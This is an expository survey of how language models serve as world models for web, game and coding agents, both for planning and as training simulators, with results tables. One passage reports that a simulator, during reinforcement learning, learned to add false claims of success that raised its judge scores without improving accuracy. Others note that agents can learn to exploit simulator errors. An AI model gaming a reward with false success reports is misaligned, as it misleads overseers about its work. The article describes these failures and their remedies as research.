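*Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces a web agent called WebDreamer. In one example, the agent is on a shopping site and needs to find a disk. It considers clicking "Office Products", clicking "Electronics" and typing "Disk" into a text box. The language model first drops any actions that look irrelevant. For each remaining action, it writes a short description of how the page would change. It can then imagine a second action on the predicted page and describe its result.

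GPT-4o rates each simulated run as complete (1), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0), and WebDreamer averages the ratings over several runs. "Electronics" gets the highest score, 0.8 (for example, from three ratings of 1 and two of 0.5). The agent clicks it, reads the real page and proposes new actions.

The agent could instead try each link on the real site and go back if it doesn't help. Some web agents run tree search this way, but they can't undo an order they have submitted. On a test site, researchers can return to an earlier page by resetting everything and repeating the clicks that led there, but live websites don't offer a reset.

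### Results of the first systems

*Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (Hao, Gu and colleagues, 2023) introduced RAP, which uses a language model inside Monte Carlo tree search. The same model proposes actions, predicts the next state and helps to compute the reward, according to the survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026). From each new state, RAP simulates further steps until it reaches an end state, much as early Go programs played positions out.

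The main test was Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking up to five blocks in a given order. The table shows how often each method solved puzzles that need two, four or six moves.

| Method | 2 moves | 4 moves | 6 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-33B, reasoning step by step | 17% | 2% | 0% |
| LLaMA-33B, any of 10 plans correct | 23% | 7% | 0% |
| GPT-4, reasoning step by step | 50% | 63% | 40% |
| RAP with LLaMA-33B, 10 searches of the tree | 100% | 86% | 26% |
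| RAP with LLaMA-33B, 20 searches of the tree | 100% | 88% | 42% |

RAP let a weak model outperform a much stronger one, but it also used information that the others lacked. Ordinary code listed the legal moves in each state and counted how many of the goal's conditions the state met. With a larger model, RAP solved 51% of puzzles of up to 12 moves, but only 9% of the longest ones.

On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, RAP raised accuracy from 29.4% to 48.6%. A simple vote among ten ordinary answers reached 46.8%, so most of that gain didn't require a world model. RAP reached 51.6% when it also combined the answers from its searches. Current models score well on both tests, and RAP now matters mainly because later designs grew out of it.

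WebDreamer dropped the tree and looked only one step ahead in its main tests. All the agents in this table used GPT-4o.

| Test | Tasks | Acting directly | WebDreamer | Tree search on the site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisualWebArena | 233 | 17.6% | 23.6% | 26.2% |
| Online-Mind2Web | 100 | 26.0% | 37.0% | not feasible |
| Mind2Web-Live | 104 | 20.2% | 25.0% | not feasible |

The gains on live websites were 11 more tasks in one test and 5 in the other. On VisualWebArena's shopping tasks, WebDreamer took an average of 179 seconds, compared with 88 for acting directly and 786 for tree search. When Gu and colleagues had GPT-4o score the proposed actions without simulating them, it helped only a little, which suggests that most of the benefit came from simulating the results.

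*Web Agents with World Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2024) first tested whether language models could predict the results of their actions on web pages. Four leading models of the time were given an action and two similar pages, and had to pick the page that would follow. They were right 55% of the time on average, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. In another test, GPT-4o picked the correct action from ten candidates 53% of the time, and 73% when it was shown the true result of each, so accurate predictions would have been useful.

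Chae and colleagues trained a separate world model on recorded browsing. It describes only what an action would change on a page, because the full text averages about 4,000 tokens (word fragments) and most of it stays the same. The agent simulates one step for each candidate action. Tree search on the website itself costs 6.8 times as much to run. Li and colleagues judge the agent's performance competitive with tree-search agents. On WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on simulated websites, tree search had raised GPT-4o's success rate from 15.0% to 19.2%.

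SimuRA, from Deng, Hou and colleagues (2025), summarizes each page in words and simulates high-level actions instead of individual clicks. It completed 32.2% of flight searches, while an existing web agent completed none. That agent differed from SimuRA in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of simulation. SimuRA also completed up to 124% more tasks than a matched agent that planned without simulating, which is a fairer baseline. If this largest gain was on flight searches, the matched agent completed about 14% of them.

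### Why simulated pages get worse with each step

WebDreamer did best when it simulated one step ahead. Simulating two or three steps still beat acting without simulation, but by a smaller margin. Gu and colleagues found that the language model tended to generate convenient actions, such as clicking a filter that the predicted page didn't contain. After a few such steps, every option seemed to lead toward the goal, so the scores no longer separated good actions from bad ones.

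Short descriptions add to the problem because a summary of what changed leaves out the rest of the page, which the next prediction may depend on. Li and colleagues report that, as the simulation grew longer, such summaries got worse faster than the other formats Gu and colleagues compared.

Errors also accumulate when a model predicts full pages. The world model that Huang and colleagues started with predicted the next WebShop page exactly right 79% of the time. If errors were independent, it would predict five pages in a row exactly right only 31% of the time. Many of those errors are harmless, but a page that omits the product the agent is looking for can ruin the plan even if every other word is correct. On a common measure of text similarity, pages missing the target product scored higher (0.97) than pages missing only irrelevant content (0.86).

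Huang and colleagues therefore trained their model to preserve the agent's next decision, with the reward

R = −| ℓ(predicted page) − ℓ(real page) |

where ℓ is the average log probability per token that a fixed language model gives to the next action in the recording. If the real page gives that action −0.2 and the predicted page gives it −2.2, the reward is −2. The idea resembles value equivalence, with the agent's choice in place of its expected return.

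The new model made longer simulations more reliable. The researchers took the tasks that an agent could solve in the real store, had it solve them in the simulator, and replayed those actions in the real store. For Qwen3-8B, the share that still succeeded rose from 34.5% to 48.3%. But the new model hardly improved one-step planning. Qwen3-8B solved three more of the 200 tasks than with the original world model, and GPT-4o solved one more.

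### Simulators written as code

A language model can also write a simulator instead of acting as one. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of WorldCoder, in which a language model writes Python functions for the state, the effects of actions and the rewards. The program applies the same rules throughout a rollout, though some of them may be wrong. It also runs fast enough for an ordinary search to test thousands of rollouts.

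In 2025, Wolfgang Lehrach and colleagues introduced Code World Models, a game-playing system in which a language model translates a game's rules into Python and Monte Carlo tree search uses the program to choose moves. According to Li and colleagues, the system matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro on most of the games tested. The approach suits games because their rules are complete and easy to state. It is harder to apply to websites, whose responses depend on code and data that the agent can't see.

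Mind-Studio, from Dong, Zheng and colleagues (2026), uses a language model to write simulators for Atari games from recorded play. The model receives the most informative moments, such as collisions, and a file describing the game's objects, controls and layout. The resulting program shows where each possible action would lead if the player held it for 8 or 16 frames. A language model then reads these previews and picks an action. Dong and colleagues used a language model instead of a conventional search partly because the breadth-first search in an earlier system, PoE-World, was too slow to finish in their tests.

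In the shooting game Assault, Mind-Studio predicted the player's exact final position for 91% of the previewed actions, compared with 36% for PoE-World and 7% for language models that predicted the result directly. Better predictions didn't always lead to better play. In Montezuma's Revenge, Mind-Studio correctly predicted the results of 49% of the actions Qwen3-Coder chose, and PoE-World almost none, yet Qwen3-Coder completed five of the eight subgoals with either simulator. Across 56 comparisons between simulators, the more accurate one led to a better result in 16, the same result in 28 and a worse one in 12. One reason better predictions didn't always help is that Mind-Studio's programs are deterministic, so they can't represent enemies that move or reappear at random.

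### Agents that gain little from a perfect simulator

In January 2026, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues published *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*. They gave nine models that can process both images and text access to a simulator, and let each model decide when to use it. Four of the tests were crossing a frozen lake without falling in, navigating a house, moving objects with a robot arm and solving Sokoban puzzles. In these tests, the simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so its predictions were correct.

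The table shows each model's average success rate and the share of tasks in which it used the simulator at least once.

| Model | Without simulator | With optional simulator | Tasks in which it was used |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 22% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 36% | 18% |
| GPT-5 mini | 41% | 43% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 47% | 48% | 21% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 35% | 27% | 99.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 42% | 38% | 66% |
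| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 20% | 20% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 40% | 34% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 37% | 33% | 22% |

Six of the nine models did worse with the simulator, one did the same, and the two GPT-5 models improved. Qian and colleagues report a decline of up to 5% in their summary, but Llama 4 Maverick's average fell by 8 points. When the researchers required the models to simulate before acting, average performance dropped further on every task.

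GPT-5 improved only slightly overall, but it improved more in two games. Its success rate rose from 77% to 89% on the frozen lake and from 6% to 14% in Sokoban. The published usage rates imply that each game had 64 levels, so these gains are about eight and five levels.

The models also answered questions about objects and space in pictures. For these questions, the simulator was Wan2.1, a video generator that sometimes produced flawed images. Four models used it for fewer than 1% of the questions, and GPT-5 never used it. No model's average accuracy changed by more than one point.

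Qian and colleagues report that agents misused predictions in about 15% of cases. In the four interactive tests, agents often repeated the same actions or kept making new plans without carrying them out. Success was lower when agents called the simulator more often, though this may be partly because agents ask for more simulations on hard tasks. GPT-4o helped classify the causes of success and failure, so the exact proportions are uncertain.

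The rules of the experiment might explain some of the failures in the interactive tests, but errors in the simulator can't. In the published procedure, simulated and real actions both use up the agent's limited turns, so the more an agent simulates, the fewer real moves it can make. Each simulation also starts from the agent's current position, so a single simulated move may not reveal a mistake that only matters several moves later.

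These results are compatible with WebDreamer's because the two systems use simulation differently. WebDreamer's program makes the language model compare several actions every time, while Qian and colleagues left the whole process to the agent. Their agents often used the simulator to confirm a single guess. Qian and colleagues recommend simulating several possibilities and comparing them, as the propose, simulate and score loop does.

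The experiment didn't include Claude or Gemini, and all its models date from 2025 or earlier, so stronger models may do better. Mind-Studio's tests provide a little evidence about Claude and Gemini, because Dong and colleagues tested planners with both Mind-Studio's previews and exact previews from the real game. Claude Sonnet 4 completed all eight subgoals in Montezuma's Revenge with exact previews and five with Mind-Studio's. But Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0 in Assault with exact previews and 42 with Mind-Studio's less accurate ones. Each result comes from a single run, and no planner played without previews.

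### Learning when to look ahead

In *Imagine-then-Plan* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the agent chooses how many steps to simulate before each action, and it can choose none. It imagines one sequence of actions and results, checks it for problems, and then decides what to do. One version relies on instructions alone, and another learns through training how many steps to simulate.

The trained version starts from recordings of expert behavior. For each recorded action, the researchers choose the number of simulated steps k that maximizes

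log p(expert's action | k simulated steps) − λk

where p is the agent's probability of choosing the expert's action and λ is a charge for each step. Suppose the log probability is −1.0 without simulation, −0.5 after one step and −0.45 after two. With λ = 0.1, the totals are −1.0, −0.6 and −0.65, so the agent learns to simulate one step in that situation. It then practices in the real environment, where its reward also includes a charge for simulation.

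Liu and colleagues tested both versions on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text. With Qwen3-8B, the version without agent training succeeded 41.4% of the time, compared with 28.6% for RAP and 19.3% for an agent that reasoned but didn't simulate. The trained version reached 88.6%, compared with 82.1% for the best of the main competing training methods.

Much of the trained agent's advantage came from practice. Without it, the agent's success rate was 71.4%, about the same as the 70.7% of an agent that only imitated experts. The main competing methods learned from recordings without this kind of practice, so comparing them with the trained agent can't show how much of the gain came from learning when to simulate and how much from practicing the tasks.

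The results support varying how far the agent looks ahead. When the agent always simulated the same number of steps, its success rate was highest at three steps and fell with more, as the predictions became less accurate. Choosing the number of steps for each situation gave a higher success rate and used less computation.

An agent can also simulate outcomes as part of its own reasoning. The agent in *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* (2026) proposes actions, predicts their consequences and selects the sequence it expects to make the most progress. The paper refers to a proof that adding a reasonably accurate world model to any policy can't make the policy worse. But Qian and colleagues' agents did get worse with an exact model, so such a guarantee must assume that the agent uses the predictions correctly. Agents can learn to do this through training,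 and language-model simulators can provide the practice. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) discusses this use alongside planning.

### Tree search and reasoning models

*Reasoning models* are language models that learn to write long chains of thought before answering. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its R1-Zero model mainly by rewarding correct final answers to problems with checkable solutions. DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that the training raised accuracy on a US high school math competition from 15.6% to 71.0%, without tree search.

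DeepSeek had also tried an approach based on AlphaZero. The model divided its answers into steps, and Monte Carlo tree search, guided by a value model, looked for good sequences of steps. DeepSeek trained both models on the answers the search found, then repeated the process.

DeepSeek reported two obstacles. The first was the number of possible continuations. A chess position typically has a few dozen legal moves, but a language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of more than 100,000, which allows over 10¹⁵ continuations of three tokens. DeepSeek limited how many branches the search could add at each point, but the model then tended to get stuck on answers that were better than similar ones without being the best overall. Second, DeepSeek found it hard to train the value model, which guided every step of the search, to judge unfinished reasoning accurately.

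DeepSeek's search failed to keep improving the model because it couldn't identify promising partial answers. Predicting the next state was easy, since adding a step to an answer just produces a longer answer. AlphaProof also has to choose from many possible steps, but Lean rejects invalid ones and confirms when a proof is complete. DeepSeek noted that tree search can still improve answers after training if a good value model is available, so its failed attempt doesn't rule out search in general.

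Outsiders know little about whether today's strongest reasoning models use explicit search. When OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, the AI researcher François Chollet speculated that it searched over chains of thought, similarly to AlphaZero. An OpenAI researcher replied that o3's predecessor, o1, was just a language model trained with reinforcement learning, and that o3 came from more of the same training. Google said in 2025 that its Deep Think mode explores several ideas in parallel, which doesn't require a search tree. A model can also consider an action, predict its result and backtrack in the ordinary text of its chain of thought, so it may be simulating outcomes even without a separate program controlling the process.

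## Training language-model agents with outcome prediction

An agent that simulates several outcomes before every action needs extra computation each time it acts. Prediction can also be useful during training. A language model can simulate a website or terminal for the agent to practice in, much as Dyna and Dreamer practice in their own models. Alternatively, the agent itself can learn to predict what its actions will do.

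### Language models as practice environments

Real software is hard to train agents on because some actions can't be undone, many business systems are closed to outsiders, and simulating a phone or desktop takes a virtual machine. A language-model simulator only has to generate the text that the software would return.

The Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen team built two such simulators, with 35 billion and 397 billion parameters, and described them in *Qwen-AgentWorld*. They cover web search, terminals, software engineering, Android phones, web browsing, desktop operating systems, and tools connected through MCP, a standard interface between agents and other software. For phones, browsers and desktops, the simulators read and write a text description of the screen. The training data include more than 10 million recorded runs in real environments, and training has three stages:

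1. *Continued pretraining.* The model learns to predict real responses from recorded runs, and also reads texts on subjects such as law, medicine and finance.
2. *Fine-tuning.* The model learns to reason before each prediction, using 7,094 selected examples.
3. *Reinforcement learning.* The model makes predictions and receives a reward for their accuracy. A language-model judge supplies 90% of the reward, and exact checks by a program supply 10%.

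To measure accuracy, the team recorded how real environments responded to agents' actions, then had each simulator predict 2,170 of those responses. GPT-5.2 compared each prediction with the real response and scored the prediction for format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and quality. Calculated results had to match exactly, but timestamps only had to be plausible. The table gives scores out of 100, with the average covering all seven domains.

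| Simulator | Average | Terminal | Software engineering | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-AgentWorld, 397B | 58.7 | 57.7 | 68.5 | 37.8 |
| Same model before this training | 54.7 | 55.3 | 64.4 | 30.8 |
| Qwen-AgentWorld, 35B | 56.4 | 54.0 | 65.6 | 36.7 |
| Same model before this training | 47.7 | 46.1 | 47.6 | 26.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 58.3 | 53.7 | 66.3 | 37.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.8 | 57.5 | 64.6 | 29.3 |

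Training clearly helped, especially for the smaller model. Reinforcement learning rewarded the larger model for the same five qualities that the benchmark measures, so its half-point lead over GPT-5.4 means little. Search was the hardest domain for every model, because predicting search results requires knowing what is on the web.

### What agents gained from simulated practice

The team then used the larger simulator to train agents. In one experiment, a 35-billion-parameter agent practiced in 4,000 simulated environments modeled on OpenClaw, a platform for agents that handle email, scheduling and files. Its score rose from 65.4 to 69.7 on one test and from 47.9 to 55.0 on another. When the agent practiced with Qwen3.6-Plus instead, a less accurate simulator, it scored 66.7 and 47.8, which shows that the quality of the simulator matters.

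Practice in a simulator alone didn't reliably improve agents that use MCP tools. It lowered their success rate on the Tool Decathlon benchmark from 32.4% to 31.5% and raised it on MCPMark from 21.5% to 24.6%. The team also tried giving the simulator instructions for each task to return errors or incomplete results that would expose the agent's weaknesses. With these instructions, the success rate reached 36.1% on Tool Decathlon and 33.8% on MCPMark. The team attributes the poor results without instructions to a lack of information about the simulated environment. But the instructions also made practice harder, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the added information from that of the added difficulty.

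The claim that simulation can beat real practice comes from an experiment in which one agent trained with a live search engine and another with simulated search results. On WideSearch, a test of gathering facts from the real web, both agents started with an F1 score of about 34. Training raised the score to 50.3 for the agent that used simulated results and 45.6 for the one that used the live search engine.

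However, the two agents practiced under different conditions. The simulator was designed to leave full answers out of its search results, so the agent trained on it had to open pages to find them. By the end of training, this agent opened pages about 4 times per task, up from 2.5, while the agent trained on the live search engine had dropped to 1.5. This suggests that harder practice taught better search habits. Showing that simulation itself was responsible would require shortening the live search results in the same way.

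### How an agent can learn a simulator's mistakes

If a simulator shows a file as saved even though its folder doesn't exist, an agent trained in it has no reason to learn to create the folder first. This is model exploitation if the agent comes to prefer skipping that step. An agent trained with simulated search may also learn invented facts about the real world.

The Qwen team dealt with invented facts by setting the search tasks in fictional worlds. It generated 1,000 worlds, each with a database of 300 to 500 rows that kept the simulated pages consistent. One world has a smartphone market in 2029, with real brands but invented models. The agent can't answer from memory and is less likely to confuse the invented facts with real ones. It can still learn false lessons about how search engines behave, so the tests on the real web remain necessary.

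During reinforcement learning, the simulator also began adding phrases to its predictions claiming that an operation had succeeded. These phrases raised its scores from the judge without making the predictions more accurate. An agent practicing with such a simulator would see false reports of success. The team's remedies included the exact checks and a rule that the judge give no credit for such phrases where the response had to match exactly.

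Other simulators also stay close to real data. DreamGym, introduced in *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (2025), predicts each result by reasoning step by step and drawing on stored experience. It also generates new tasks that are difficult but solvable at the agent's current level. Li and colleagues describe DynaWeb as predicting only what an action changes on a web page, then applying that change to the old page. This makes mistaken changes to the rest of the page less likely, and the agent can keep practicing on the updated page.

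A simulator's accuracy also depends on which recorded runs it is trained on. *MLE-World* (2026) trains a model to predict the output of machine-learning programs, using both successful and failed runs by five different agents. A simulator trained only on successful runs would be least accurate on faulty programs, which an agent most needs to recognize. Using several agents also helps the simulator make accurate predictions for an agent that behaves differently from those in its training data.

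### Teaching the agent itself to predict

The Qwen team also trained a 35-billion-parameter model to predict environment responses, then used it as an agent with no further training. Its success rate rose from 33.3% to 39.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, and from 64.5% to 67.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. In one task, it correctly predicted that a mail server would reject an unknown recipient before looking up where to send the message, so it changed the list of recipients. The original model kept adjusting the delivery settings until time ran out.

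After the extra training, predictions in the model's reasoning were right 78.3% of the time, up from 69.9% before. This is consistent with better foresight, but the only control was the model before the extra training. Reinforcement learning on another difficult reasoning task might also have helped.

Meta trained its Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter model released in September 2025, on records of Python execution and of agents working in isolated software environments (*CWM*, 2025). The model learned about the consequences of running code from these records. If a program starts with `total = 0` and then adds 2 and 5, an execution record can show the variable changing from 0 to 2 to 7, while the source code contains only the instructions.

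Code World Model solved 65.8% of SWE-bench Verified with extra computation at test time. That score doesn't show how much execution records helped, and Meta presents the model's general coding results as independent of its ability to simulate programs. Ge, Ruan and colleagues (2026) point out in *ANTE* that the later reinforcement learning also didn't check or reward the model's predictions.

### When every edit returns the same message

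A coding agent that edits a file usually gets a confirmation such as "file updated," whether or not the edit fixed the bug. A model that predicts this message with certainty has a training loss of −log(1) = 0, so it has nothing more to learn from it. If the model instead predicts test results, and half of all edits pass, giving every edit a 50% chance of passing results in an average loss of log 2, or about 0.69. The model can lower that loss only by learning to tell working edits from broken ones.

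Qwen-AgentWorld gives such messages less weight when pretraining its simulator. If a response mostly repeats the action, only 5% of its tokens count toward the loss, whereas all of them count if the response is mostly new information. This avoids wasting training on confirmations, but it gives the model no information about whether the edit worked.

*Predict the Product, Not the Observation* (Yu, 2026) proposes predicting the state of the program instead. Its method, PreVision, trains an agent to forecast whether the code will pass the official tests and how the finished program will behave. The official results matter because an agent's own tests can pass when the official ones fail. During training, PreVision inserts verified forecasts into the agent's reasoning at important decisions, and the agent learns to make and act on such forecasts.

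Compared with an agent trained only to act, PreVision raised task success by 10.4 percentage points on the SWE-MM benchmark set and by 7.7 points on a set that combines SWE-rebench V2 and ScaleSWE. The PreVision agent's forecasts also improved, which supports Yu's explanation that foresight led to better actions. But the verified forecasts also added information about outcomes to the training text, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gain came from that information and how much came from forecasting before each decision.

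### Writing forecasts without foresight

An agent can learn to write convincing forecasts without learning to predict. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizing the Future*, call this the *format-capability gap*. They tried to close it in a 2-billion-parameter model by introducing forecasts earlier in training:

1. Take a large set of recorded agent runs and insert forecasts at random points. Another language model writes each forecast after seeing what happened next, and estimates the chance of success.
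2. Fine-tune the agent to write a forecast in a fixed format before it acts.
3. Use reinforcement learning to reward correct answers, forecasts whose key terms appear later in the run, and accurate estimates of success.

The reward for an estimate q is

R = I − (q − I)²

where I is 1 if the agent succeeds and 0 if it fails. An agent that claims an 80% chance of success gets 0.96 if it succeeds and −0.64 if it fails. If its true chance is 30%, it gets −0.16 on average by claiming 80% and 0.09 by claiming 30%. For any fixed chance of success, the honest estimate earns the most. This matters because the method also rewards actions that the agent is confident about, and without a penalty for false confidence the agent could gain by always claiming to be certain.

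The table gives average accuracy on seven sets of search questions after reinforcement learning.

| Recorded runs used in early training | No written forecasts | Written forecasts | Written forecasts, with rewards for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 46.1% | 47.0% | not tested |
| With forecasts inserted | 45.2% | 49.1% | 50.6% |

The inserted forecasts helped only when the agent also wrote its own forecasts before acting, which is evidence against the idea that they simply gave the network better representations. The two groups learned from the same recorded runs, but the inserted text was extra data written by another model that had access to the outcome. The gains were smaller on competition mathematics, where average accuracy rose from 28.0% with ordinary training to 29.5% with the full method.

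### Separating foresight from other gains

Ge and colleagues ran the most informative controls for coding agents. Before each action, their agent, ANTE, writes a short summary, predicts whether the next check will pass, and states whether it trusts that prediction. If it predicts that an edit would fix one test but break other parts of the program, it can choose a different edit instead. Running the command then shows whether the prediction was right.

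A correct trusted forecast earns α, and a wrong one costs

γ = αq* / (1 − q*)

where q* is the target accuracy. With q* = 0.75 and α = 1, a wrong forecast costs 3, so trusting a forecast pays on average only if it is right more than 75% of the time. Declining to trust it has a small fixed cost, which discourages the agent from always declining. These rewards come from real execution, so the agent can't earn them by exploiting a simulator. Over the course of training, the accuracy of its forecasts rose from 44% to 69%.

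The table shows how 32-billion-parameter agents performed on SWE-bench Verified after reinforcement learning. All were first trained on the same recorded runs and tool calls.

| Agent | Issues solved |
|---|---|
| Reasons and acts | 51.0% |
| Also writes a summary of past steps | 52.4% |
| Writes forecasts and learns from their results | 54.2% |
| Full ANTE, which also rewards individual steps | 57.2% |

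The second agent is a useful control because it writes extra text without predicting anything. Forecasting adds 1.8 points over that agent, and rewarding individual steps adds another 3.0. This better way of assigning credit therefore accounts for about half of ANTE's advantage over the simplest agent, although it needs forecasts to check.

ANTE also improved on tests that involve no software environment. On a 2025 high school mathematics competition, its accuracy was 80.0%, compared with 63.3% for the simplest agent, a difference of five problems out of 30. Ge and colleagues think its foresight transferred to new subjects. But the agent had no tool results to predict, so the training may just as well have improved its reasoning in general.

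Coding agents may also have some foresight that they never write down. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) describes how to look for it by training probes on a model's internal activity to predict properties of the program up to 50 steps later. But a probe could succeed partly by recognizing an easy task. In *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, Assunção (2026) tested how well different predictors distinguished failed runs from successful ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A score based only on how hard an issue was for other models reached 0.92, while predictors that read the run reached about 0.62. A forecast that mostly reflects difficulty can be accurate on average but useless for choosing between two edits to the same program.

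Ge and colleagues tested ANTE's forecasts directly by using them to choose actions. When ANTE predicted a failure or had low confidence in its forecast, it proposed three alternatives and carried out the one with the best forecast. This raised the success rate from 27.2% to 28.6% for a 7-billion-parameter agent and from 46.2% to 48.6% for a 14-billion-parameter agent. The 32-billion-parameter agent gained only 0.6 points, less than the 1.1-point standard error of its original score.
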